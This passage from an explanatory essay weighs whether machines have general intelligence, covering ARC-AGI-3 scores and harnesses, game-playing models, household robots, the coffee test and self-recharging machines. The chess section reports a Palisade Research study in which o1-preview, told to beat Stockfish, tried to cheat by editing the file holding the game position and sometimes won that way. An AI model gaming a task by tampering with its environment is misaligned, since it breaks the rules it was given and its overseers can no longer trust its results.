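The person scores highest because she handled many situations that neither her earlier knowledge nor the evening's practice had covered. The full measure averages over many tasks, so someone who learned only card games quickly wouldn't score well. The measure also defines the denominator in Yudkowsky's division by resources, at least for learning. But nobody can calculate these shares exactly, because they depend on shortest programs, like the K in Legg and Hutter's formula.

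Priors are the hardest number to estimate for general-purpose models. Suppose a model learns the card game in one evening from the same practice as the person, but was already trained on thousands of guides to similar games, which puts its priors at 0.8. Its efficiency is then 0.5, half of hers, although someone watching them play would see no difference. People also have extensive priors from evolution and years of ordinary life, and nobody has measured those either.

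Chollet's practical solution was to build tests that require only knowledge nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can bump into each other. His first test, from 2019, consists of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models that had only learned to predict text did badly, but models trained with reinforcement learning improved quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% for that Anthropic model.

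Training may have covered these puzzles too well by then. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, found possible evidence of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3. The prompt gave the puzzles as numbers and didn't mention colours, but the model's written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the puzzles use for those numbers.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation wanted its first interactive test to be harder to prepare for. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test's 135 small games, most of which are secret. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players must work out for themselves what the keys do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and they pause until the player moves, so fast reflexes don't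 help.

A player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and make a plan. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the combined length of two separate programs.

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The often-quoted figure that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game was solved by at least one person, not that a typical person can solve them all. The median attempt, successful or not, lasted 7.4 minutes.

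The score depends on the number of moves. For each level a player completes,

level score = (human moves ÷ player's moves)²

The human figure comes from roughly the middle performer among the people who completed the level. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose an AI system matches the human figure on level one, takes twice as many moves on level two and four times as many on level three, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its score for the game is

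(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ 15 = 11%

It completed three of the five levels, but most people would probably take a score of 11% to mean something much worse. The very low early scores could be misread in the same way. A system would score about 0.5% if it completed only the first level of every five-level game and took between three and four times as many moves as a person.

That was the best result for a general-purpose model when the test came out in March 2026, according to figures ARC Prize revised in April. Scores rose within six months.

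| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

### What the two harnesses show

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the last two rows. With the Standard harness, the only reasoning Astra kept from one move to the next was the notes it wrote in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

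The adapter mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Adapter runs were also more than three times as fast. Since the adapter contains no rules or strategies for the games, most of Astra's trouble with the Standard harness must have come from losing its own earlier work.

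OpenAI had already found the same problem with an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI estimated that an average human tester would score 48%. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted such settings as long as they are available to every customer and were not developed for the test.

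A harness built for particular games can help a model on one game and not on another. Before the test's release, researchers at Duke University and elsewhere built harnesses around three of the public games. With the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game, much as IBM's engineers supplied Watson with routines for rhyming clues.

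The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter is better for comparing a model with people, since the human testers also remembered what they were thinking a minute earlier. Astra did better than people by that comparison, using fewer moves at maximum effort than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

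Astra did this by keeping shorthand notes on where things were and what each control did. One line recorded that on turn five the player was at a certain point, carrying nothing and facing west. In a separate trial that allowed it to run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. MuZero also learned models of its games, but from enormous amounts of play, whereas Astra built one during its first attempt.

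However, the test counts moves but not the reasoning between them. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers around $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved. Of the factors in Chollet's formula, the test measures experience quite well but doesn't measure priors, meaning what Astra knew beforehand, although its designers tried to make prior knowledge useless.

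ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the same moves always produce the same result. Outside such games, the same action can have different results, as when two landlords respond differently to the same letter from a tenant.

### Unfamiliar video games and chess

Commercial video games are closer to everyday life in that the player has to make sense of a cluttered three-dimensional scene. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, plays such games using the on-screen image and a virtual keyboard and mouse. It uses the general-purpose model Gemini and was trained on recordings of people playing.

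DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in two games that were not part of this training, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. It completed more tasks in both games than the first SIMA. DeepMind also reported that SIMA 2 could apply what it had learned about mining in one game to harvesting in another, and that it improved in new games by practising tasks that Gemini set and judged. It still struggled with long tasks and remembered only a short stretch of recent play.

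This is better evidence of transfer than anything Gato showed, but the test was less demanding than ARC-AGI-3 in another respect, because people told SIMA 2 what to do. Minecraft was also new only to the part of the system that learned from recordings, since Gemini's training data almost certainly included a great deal of text about the game.

Chess shows what general-purpose models give up for their breadth. In August 2025 Kaggle, a competition website owned by Google, held a tournament for eight such models, which had to play without a chess program's help. OpenAI's o3 won the final against xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Stockfish is at about 3,600 on the lists that compare chess programs. The usual formula for chess ratings gives

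expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(2,400 ÷ 400))

or about one point in a million games. The formula isn't reliable for such a large gap, and newer models may well play better than o3 did. But nobody in 2025 would have chosen a general-purpose model over a specialised engine to win a chess game, just as Goldfeder and colleagues would predict.

A model with tools can play chess by installing the chess engine Stockfish and passing on its suggestions. A person could beat a grandmaster the same way if the rules allowed it. A model can also use tools to cheat. In early 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o1-preview access to a computer and told it to win against Stockfish. The model tried to cheat in 37% of its games, for example by editing the file that stored the position, and won by cheating in 6%.

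Deep Blue could not have planned to edit the file. To form that plan, o1-preview had to connect a goal in chess with facts about computers, much as Kasparov would have had to connect chess with the fact that tables can be kicked. Although o1-preview played chess far worse than Deep Blue, it was broader in this respect.

### Uneven abilities

By November 2026 the newest models had moved well beyond this, though unevenly. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning a system with general ability but odd gaps.

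In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that we should expect AI models to have gaps in their abilities that would be unusual in a person. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it familiar when it resembles ours and strange when it doesn't. Human abilities tend to come in certain combinations. Someone who can explain quantum physics can nearly always count the letters in a word, so people are startled when a machine can do the first but not the second. But the machine acquired its abilities differently, so they may not come in the same combinations.

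One example from Chilson and Schwitzgebel is software that labels photographs. Researchers can make it mistake a strawberry for a poodle by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the software was responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, though critics had taken its mistakes as proof that it understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone, yet nobody concludes from them that humans lack general intelligence. KataGo's failure to recognize surrounded rings of stones could be a similar case.

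They also deny that anyone can rank all minds on a single scale, since there is no neutral way to weight each kind of task. The late-2026 results support this only in part. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reprints scores for several models on ten kinds of task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came last of four at fixing software bugs, with 61.2%, but first at automating office work, with 53.9%. Astra, which had practically solved ARC-AGI-3, scored only 41.4% on the office work and 29.8% at controlling a simulated robot. Yet Fable 5.2 came first in most of the ten categories, as one would expect if a single scale described the models fairly well.

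The idea of strange intelligence is a good reason to avoid hasty conclusions from one failure, though people could wrongly use it to excuse every failure as merely strange. We learn little from a gap in an unusual place, but a system that failed whenever a task was new would be narrow, however odd its pattern of abilities looked. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard.

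### Wide coverage or learning

Astra's near-perfect score has two possible explanations. Training may have covered so many games and puzzles that even the secret ones were similar to ones Astra had practised, or it may have made Astra good at learning games unlike any it had seen.

Developers can easily widen a model's coverage by having it invent puzzles of a certain kind, solve them and check the solutions, then training it on the reasoning that worked and repeating the process millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier tests, intentionally or not. Anthropic did not explain how Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, but The Decoder named specially prepared data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes.

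*ARC-AGI-3* argues that models in early 2026 could automate a field only if their training covered it well and a program could check the answers. It claims that human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by knowledge of the field. This overstates human ability, since the four-card puzzle suggests that human reasoning also depends on familiar material.

However, the secret games have little in common with the public ones, and the strategies researchers built for the public games often failed on other games. Training coverage alone could explain Astra's score only if Astra had practiced on a much wider range of games. That is possible, but outsiders can't check without knowing what OpenAI trained Astra on.

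To separate the explanations, a company could train two models the same way, except that the second would get no games, puzzles or writing about them. Both would then play the secret games with the same harness. If the second model failed or needed many times more moves, coverage would explain most of the success. If it did nearly as well, then practice at programming, arguing and planning must have taught it something useful in domains it wasn't trained on. The experiment would be very expensive, and it would be difficult to remove every game from the training data because games turn up in so much human writing.

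Even a good result would concern only the first few minutes in a new domain, whereas people keep what they learn and build on it for years. To test this, the two models and a group of people would need to spend weeks in a series of invented domains, each with its own rules but sharing some hidden principle with the one before. The foundation's comparison of program lengths could help ensure that the domains were neither copies of each other nor unrelated. The strongest evidence for human-like learning would be a model that had no training on games, needed no more attempts than people in the first domain, and needed fewer in the second because of what it had learned in the first.

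## Whether machines can act in unfamiliar physical places

The games in ARC-AGI-3 don't change until the player moves, and every key press works as intended. In a kitchen, milk can boil over while the cook is thinking, and a cup can slip from her hand and break. Some roboticists consider physical competence the hardest part of intelligence and don't accept success on a screen as evidence that a machine could cope in an unfamiliar house.

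In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a paradox that Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* summarises this way: tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and the reverse. Computers can do complicated mathematics, but most robots can't fold laundry or turn a doorknob. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent. People find walking easy because they inherit a brain well adapted to it, so how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is to program.

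The paradox also influenced what researchers meant by AGI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that as robots continued to struggle with objects, common definitions of AGI narrowed to tasks a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a robot can react to the world without a representation of it, and he had already built robots that did so. Genghis, a six-legged walker from the late 1980s, climbed over rough ground without a map because each leg responded to its own sensors. A company he co-founded later sold the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner whose early versions also followed simple rules about bumps and edges. Roombas work in millions of homes that their makers never saw, but they can only clean the floor.

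Handling objects has proved much harder. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks wrote that the dominant robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Companies such as Tesla and Figure planned to train human-shaped robots on videos of people doing chores. Brooks thinks videos leave out the most important data, which come from touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. The neuroscientist Roland Johansson filmed a woman taking seven seconds to remove a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

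Brooks also doubts that enough data will solve the problem, as it did for speech, images and text. He argues that in those cases engineers first converted the data into a useful form, using methods that people had developed for sending sound, pictures and writing to each other. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. He expected the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. According to Scientific American, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said in March 2025 that the problem would be solved within a few years. Both men had a commercial interest, since Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and Nvidia sells chips for robots.

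The match experiment is good evidence that touch makes people quick and sure, but the woman still lit the match with no feeling in her fingertips. A slow robot with good cameras might still be useful for many chores. Brooks's case is stronger for jobs in which the fingers block the view of the work, such as buttoning a shirt.

### The engine block and the coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm can improvise with objects as living things do, even if it controls a robot body. They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to someone with a goal. An engine block, for example, can hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down papers or crack a coconut. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, or deduce from its use as a paperweight that it can crack a coconut. They say a program can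 only recombine the categories its makers gave it, so it can't find a use that those categories didn't already imply.

In one thought experiment, a robot has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. If it moves at random, it may bump into the block and detect a hard, sharp corner. It may also find that the block slides to the left. Neither discovery opens the coconut, so the robot can't tell which one is useful and would have no sign of progress until the coconut happened to crack.

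Roli and colleagues are right that nobody can list every use of an object, but a robot doesn't need such a list if it can learn properties that matter for many uses. They accept that a program could work out how to open a coconut with an engine block if it knew that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is specific to that task. A model trained on text and pictures has learned a huge number of similar facts, and can combine them for two objects that nobody has ever mentioned together. It can also work out that it needs something hard before it moves anything.

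Roli and colleagues would not count this as discovering a new use, since the answer follows from what the program already knew. But a person who cracks a coconut this way usually knew about hard edges too. Roli and colleagues also point out that even in deep learning, the designers choose the data and the measure of success. But a designer who rewards a network for predicting text has not decided what it can later suggest doing with a coconut.

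*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also argues that nothing matters to a program because it has no needs, and that its actions come entirely from its inputs and not from its own history. A commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* answered that a language model's trained parameters and the text in its current context are such a history. A household robot without needs can still take its goals from the householder. The paper's objection doesn't show that robots can't find new uses for things, though a model that suggests cracking a coconut on an engine block still has to control a hand that can hold the coconut.

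### The coffee test

In a July 2007 interview with *PC World*, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleagues turned this into a test of general intelligence in 2012. In their version, which MIRI quotes, the robot enters an average American house and has to identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in a cabinet.

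Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen requires perception, search, manipulation and recovery from error. The robot has to recognise a coffee machine it has never seen and tell the water tank from the bean container. It has to look for the coffee in likely places and remember where it has already looked. It has to open doors, pour water and press buttons without breaking anything. When a drawer sticks or a red light comes on, it has to notice and try something else.

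Recovery is especially important because small failure rates compound over many steps. Suppose making coffee takes ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If it can't recover from a mistake, it makes coffee in about 35% of its attempts (0.9¹⁰). If it notices each failure and can retry that step once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job about 90%. A second try may be impossible, though, if the first one spills the coffee.

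The test doesn't specify how many houses the robot must visit, how long it may take or whether it may ask the owner a question. A robot that had practised on every popular coffee machine could pass in most kitchens without working out what the buttons do. Passing would therefore be much better evidence of breadth if the robot had never used that kind of machine.

### From camera images to movements

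Many recent household robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, made by the company Physical Intelligence. The robot it controls has a wheeled base, a torso that moves up and down, two arms with two-finger grippers, and four cameras. The network receives the camera images, the current joint positions and an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink", but no touch data.

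The network starts as a model trained on pictures and text from the web, so it can already recognise a plate. It first produces a subtask in words, such as "pick up the cup". A smaller part of the network then turns the images and the subtask into 50 successive sets of 18 or 19 numbers, which cover about one second of movement. Each set contains target positions for six joints in each arm and for both grippers, three speeds for the base, and one or two numbers for the torso. Simple controllers drive the motors towards these targets.

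The network produces the numbers with a method called flow matching. In training, software mixes recorded movements with random noise, and the network learns to predict the difference between the two. Suppose the recorded value for one joint is 0.8 and the random value is −0.2, a difference of 1.0. When the robot is working, the network starts with the random value and corrects it in ten small steps. If it predicts the difference correctly each time, every step adds 0.1 and the value ends at 0.8. Averaging the recorded movements would be simpler, but if some recordings reach around a glass on the left and others on the right, the average could send the arm into the glass.

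The part that produces movements uses the subtask but not the original instruction, so the robot carries out the subtask even if it is wrong. Black and colleagues saw robots open and close a drawer several times while putting things away.

### Trials in unfamiliar homes

The training data for the model π0.5 included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, laboratories and the web. Black and colleagues tested the robots in mock kitchens and bedrooms and in three real homes that were not in the data. In the real homes, the robots put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task. The model chose the steps for carrying out the instruction a person gave.

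Black and colleagues report that the robots consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks in each home. However, their scores measure the share of steps completed rather than tasks finished. The dishes task awards one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for getting it into the sink, so a robot that picked up all four and dropped them on the floor would score 50%. The researchers also left out cancelled trials, including some that they stopped because the robot broke down or time ran out, which a householder would count as failures.

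The experiment tests whether robots can do familiar chores in unfamiliar homes with unfamiliar objects. The best evidence that they can comes from the mock rooms, where the researchers compared models trained on the same amount of data from between 3 and 104 locations. Scores generally rose with the number of locations, and the model trained in 104 did about as well as one trained in the test rooms. Leaving out the data from other robots and the web made performance much worse, even for a model trained in the test rooms. Web data mattered most when a robot had to pick out kinds of object it had never handled, such as a funnel or safety goggles.

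In November 2025, Physical Intelligence followed π0.5 with π\*0.6, which also learned from its own practice by reinforcement learning. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a further model, from April 2026, that can receive a generated picture of how the scene should look a short time later, along with the instruction. Labels in its training data marked which recordings contained mistakes, so the model could learn from failures without imitating them.

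According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, Physical Intelligence's robot model π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms in 80% of attempts, though no one had recorded those arms folding anything. In the company's comparison, the model did about as well as experienced operators who controlled the same arms remotely and were new to the task on them. The comparison is useful because the people and the model used the same arms.

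Physical Intelligence's demonstration with an air fryer is weaker evidence. The robot loaded a sweet potato into the air fryer while a person told it what to do at each step, so the person did the planning that the coffee test requires of the robot. Ai and colleagues could then use this coaching to train the model to do the job alone. They also report that π0.7 operated an espresso machine as well as models trained specifically for that task. But π0.7's training data included recordings of earlier specialised models, so the espresso machine was probably not new to it.

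Commercial users also still rely on people. According to an account of robots packing orders published by Physical Intelligence, newer models succeed more often and tire the "remote intervention team" less.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, introduced in March 2025, is a similar model based on Gemini. DeepMind reported that it could learn some short new tasks from 100 demonstrations or fewer. Its published tests mostly involved robot arms at a laboratory table, so they provide little evidence of how well it would work in unfamiliar homes.

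### An outside test at 124 sites

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest independent test so far, run in September and October 2026. The team tested five vision-language-action models, including π0.5, and three general-purpose AI agents at sites including offices, libraries, parks, food courts, factories and homes. The team is not part of Physical Intelligence, but it used datasets from another robot model, MolmoAct2, and appears to share a member with that project.

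In one part of the test, none of the systems had been trained on the specific task. Evaluators ran two systems one after the other with the same robot, objects and instruction, without knowing which was which. After 5,699 such comparisons at 124 sites, Nguyen and colleagues concluded that every system struggled to complete tasks reliably. The general-purpose agents did about as well as the models built for robots. This may mean that knowledge from text and pictures helps robots more than Brooks's argument suggests, or only that the models built for robots were not very good.

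In the other part, the robot models could first learn from 100 demonstrations of each task, which people recorded on the same robot in the same place as the test. This part measures how well a model learns a new task in a familiar place. Even so, no model completed any of the five tasks on a walking humanoid. Their average progress through the steps ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

On the other three types of robot, π0.5 came first on two and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 on one. The models' rankings agreed only weakly from one robot to another, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A model's rank before the demonstrations also did not predict its rank afterwards. A good result with one robot body and one set of chores is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform with others.

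No robot passed the coffee test in these trials, and nobody appears to have published a trial in which one did. In January 2024 Figure released a video of its humanoid making coffee, but the robot had trained for the task, and the pod and the machine were right in front of it. The table compares the four parts of the test with the closest evidence up to November 2026.

| Part of the test | Closest evidence | Still missing |
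|---|---|---|
| Perception | π0.5 picked out kinds of object it had never handled | working out an unfamiliar machine's controls |
| Search | π0.7 followed instructions in unseen kitchens | finding coffee when nobody says where it is |
| Manipulation | π0.7 operated an espresso machine | doing so with an unfamiliar machine in a strange house |
| Recovery | robots in RoboColosseum made partial progress | completing the job reliably after something goes wrong |

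### Driverless cars in new cities

Driverless cars have gone much further outside the laboratory than household robots. But in his 2013 essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser listed Google's maps of almost every American road as one of the "cheats" that made its car possible.

The maps were far less complete than that. *The Atlantic* reported in 2014 that Google had prepared the maps its cars needed for about 2,000 of the roughly four million miles of road in the United States. The car of 2013 could therefore drive itself in fewer places than Muehlhauser thought.

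Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, was still preparing each city separately in 2025. Its staff drove through the area to record lanes, kerbs, signs and crossings. They then tested the cars with a specialist behind the wheel, and later without one, before the public could ride. A car could request guidance from remote workers when its software had trouble interpreting a situation. Tesla relied mainly on cameras and said it didn't need such detailed maps. But when it began its service in Austin in June 2025, it kept the cars to part of the city and put an employee in each one.

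A tourist who picks up a hire car at a foreign airport also uses a map, but it is the same map everyone else uses, and nobody rehearses her route. The important question is how much extra work each new city takes. If a company needs much less mapping and testing for its twentieth city than for its second, its cars are probably using what they learned in earlier cities. If the work stays the same, the company is adding domains one at a time, as WolframAlpha's staff did.

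Even a mapped city can become unfamiliar. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm this, and too many requests arrived at once. Human drivers were also delayed, but they could decide for themselves when to go.

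### Measuring adaptation to a new place

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes counting every demonstration, hint and manual adjustment that a robot needs for a new task as part of the effort of adapting. A robot is adaptive if it can learn to meet new demands within its physical and safety limits, without engineers redesigning it for each task. By this standard, the survey credits π0.5 with handling a broad range of test conditions, but not arbitrary changes in its body or in how things move.

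A convincing trial would need more than three homes. A robot that works in only 37% of homes still has a 5% chance of working in all three chosen at random. If a robot worked in 20 out of 20 homes, the same reasoning would put its true success rate above 86%. The developers should not see the homes beforehand, and some homes should have types of appliance absent from the training data. A tester would ask the robot for coffee and record how many minutes it took, how many things it broke and how many hints it needed.

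The robot could be allowed to ask the householder where the mugs are, since even Amundsen had to learn from the people who lived on King William Island. Its performance would be compared with that of people who had never seen the kitchen, operating the same robot remotely and allowed to ask the same questions. Both would try again a week later, after someone had moved the coffee. If the robot needed about as much time and help as the remote operators on the first visit, and improved as much by the second, it would have shown human-like adaptation to a new place. If the operators couldn't make coffee with it either, the problem would be the robot's hands, and we would learn little about the model from its failure.

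## Whether machines can secure their own power

A robot that makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen will eventually have to recharge. Muehlhauser wrote in 2011 that Watson and WolframAlpha could not find their own electricity, but he did not specify what that would involve. Some machines could already do a version of this decades earlier.

The easiest way for a machine to secure its own power is to return to a charger in a known place, as robot vacuum cleaners do. Finding a source that nobody has pointed out is harder, because the machine has to recognise one. A machine could also get energy through people, by asking or paying for it. Being able to get energy is different from needing it. An animal that stops eating dies, so its continued existence is a need of its own, but it is debatable whether any machine has such a need.

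Most people depend on others for their energy. Fewer than 2% of American workers are employed on farms, and the rest eat what those farms and others abroad produce. When the grid failed across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, tens of millions of people lost power, and nearly all of them had to wait for engineers to restore it.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

In 1949 Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed the press two small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), used Walter's unpublished notes to work out how they operated. Each had a light sensor that turned with the front wheel, and two vacuum tubes that amplified the sensor's signal. In the dark, a steering motor kept turning the front wheel, so the robot wandered in loops. A moderate light stopped the steering motor, and the robot drove roughly towards the light.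 A very bright light restarted the motor, and the robot veered away.

Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp in a hutch. A tortoise with a fresh battery would approach the hutch and then turn away from the lamp. As the battery ran down, the tubes amplified less, so it took more light to turn the robot away. If a fresh tortoise turns away 60 centimetres from the lamp, one with a quarter of the amplification turns away at 30 centimetres, where the light is four times as strong. With an even weaker battery, the tortoise would drive right into the hutch, where the charger held it until the battery was full. The lamp would then repel it again.

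The design is clever because no part of the circuit measured the battery or represented the hutch. But Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked. According to a BBC newsreel of the time, one tortoise, Elsie, returned to its hutch to recharge when its batteries began to fail. Holland thinks someone had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering for that scene so that it would go straight in. The lamp later set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch never had a charger. Walter admitted that most of his tortoises would "perish by the wayside" if left alone. A weak battery probably made this more likely, since it also made distant lights harder to detect.

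### The Hopkins automaton

Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) had more success. *The Mobile Automaton* (APL, 1962) describes their machine, later nicknamed the Beast, which moved along corridor walls with a probe arm touching them. When its battery fell to a set level, it tried to plug into the next outlet it reached. When two switches on the probe responded to the shape of an outlet's cover plate, the machine stopped and pushed two prongs into the socket. If no current flowed, it pulled the prongs out and looked for another outlet.

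A bumper switch made the machine back up and turn when it hit something. Four sensors that normally rested on the floor dropped at the top of a staircase, which made the machine reverse. A fixed logic network turned 17 on-off signals into six on-off outputs, which determined everything the machine did. It once ran for 21 hours without help, recharging about 25 times from four outlets.

The Beast found outlets without a map, but it could use only those with a familiar cover plate at one particular height. Moravec (1998), in *Hopkins Beast*, mentions a later version that could also spot outlets from a distance by their contrast with the wall. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hopkins Beast* compares the machine's behaviour to that of single-celled creatures such as amoebae hunting bacteria. The companion page, *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, ranks the tortoises with bacteria.

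Recharging is therefore poor evidence of breadth. A machine with 17 on-off signals kept itself charged for most of a day. Watson held far more information about electricity but could not keep itself powered, because it had no plug it could move. Removing the usual power source would be a better test. If someone covered every outlet at the Beast's height, the machine would follow the wall until its battery was flat. A person in the same corridor might look behind a vending machine, borrow an extension lead or ask at reception.

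### PR2 and ordinary sockets

The PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels from the Californian company Willow Garage, could cope with a more varied building. Meeussen, Wise and colleagues (2010) describe in *Autonomous Door Opening and Plugging In with a Personal Robot* how it drove through an office, opened doors and plugged itself into ordinary sockets. Inserting a plug takes great accuracy, and a slightly misaligned camera can make a robot miss. The PR2 compared the positions of the plug and the socket in its camera images and corrected the difference. A misaligned camera shifts both by nearly the same amount, so most of the error cancels out.

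According to RobotShop's *ROS Turns 3, PR2 Rolls for 7 Days, Willow Garage Goes Crazy*, a PR2 that Willow Garage left to roam its office covered 70 kilometres in a week. When it got stuck, it could text someone, who would free it through a web page. It had needed this help twice by the time the post appeared. Unlike the Beast's switches, the text message let the robot use a person's judgement for problems that its own software did not cover.

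### Dead flies and spare batteries

The PR2 still depended on an electricity grid. Another group in Bristol tried to build robots that run on food. One of its members, Yannis Ieropoulos, pointed out in The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* that plants stay put and live on sunlight, while animals move about and eat organic matter. The group's first attempt, a robot designed to catch and ferment slugs, failed.

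Its later robots used microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and release electrons that flow through a circuit. The current is weak, so EcoBot-I, which ran on glucose, stored charge until it had enough for a short movement towards a light, according to *Microbial fuel cells*, a review of the technology. In *Energetically autonomous robots*, Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues compared sugar, fruit and dead flies as fuel for its successor, EcoBot-II. People still had to feed both robots.

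In *EcoBot-III*, Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues describe a robot with an artificial gut that could collect food and water, digest the food and get rid of the waste. In 2010 it ran for up to seven days. However, it moved very slowly and used only about 1% of the energy in its food. It also operated in an enclosed arena that the researchers had set up, so it never had to identify food or work out where to find it.

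Sunlight has worked much better. NASA's rover Opportunity ran on solar panels on Mars for more than 14 years, though its designers had planned for about three months. In winter it had to park on slopes that tilted its panels towards the sun, but people on Earth chose the slopes. Its long life therefore reflects the quality of its panels and operators much more than its own ability to find power.

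Makers of factory robots have instead tried to make the supply easier to use. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech released a video of its humanoid robot Walker S2 walking up to a rack, taking a drained battery out of its back and putting in a charged one, in about three minutes. The robot carries two batteries, so it can stay on during the swap. Swapping a battery takes better arm control than anything the Beast did, but almost no search, because UBTech designed the rack and the robot to fit each other. A Walker S2 in a building without such a rack would be worse off than a PR2.

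### Language models in charge of a robot

The machines that recharged themselves knew almost nothing about the world, but *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models, which know a great deal, in charge of a simple household robot. The robot had wheels, a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The model could look at a map, drive, take photographs, exchange messages with people and order the robot to dock with its charger. Three people did the same tasks remotely with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the room layout beforehand.

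The tasks were parts of a single job, delivering butter to someone who asks for it. Six models each attempted every task five times.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Tell which package probably contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the person who wants it has left their desk | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
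| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery and return to the charger | 40% | 100% |

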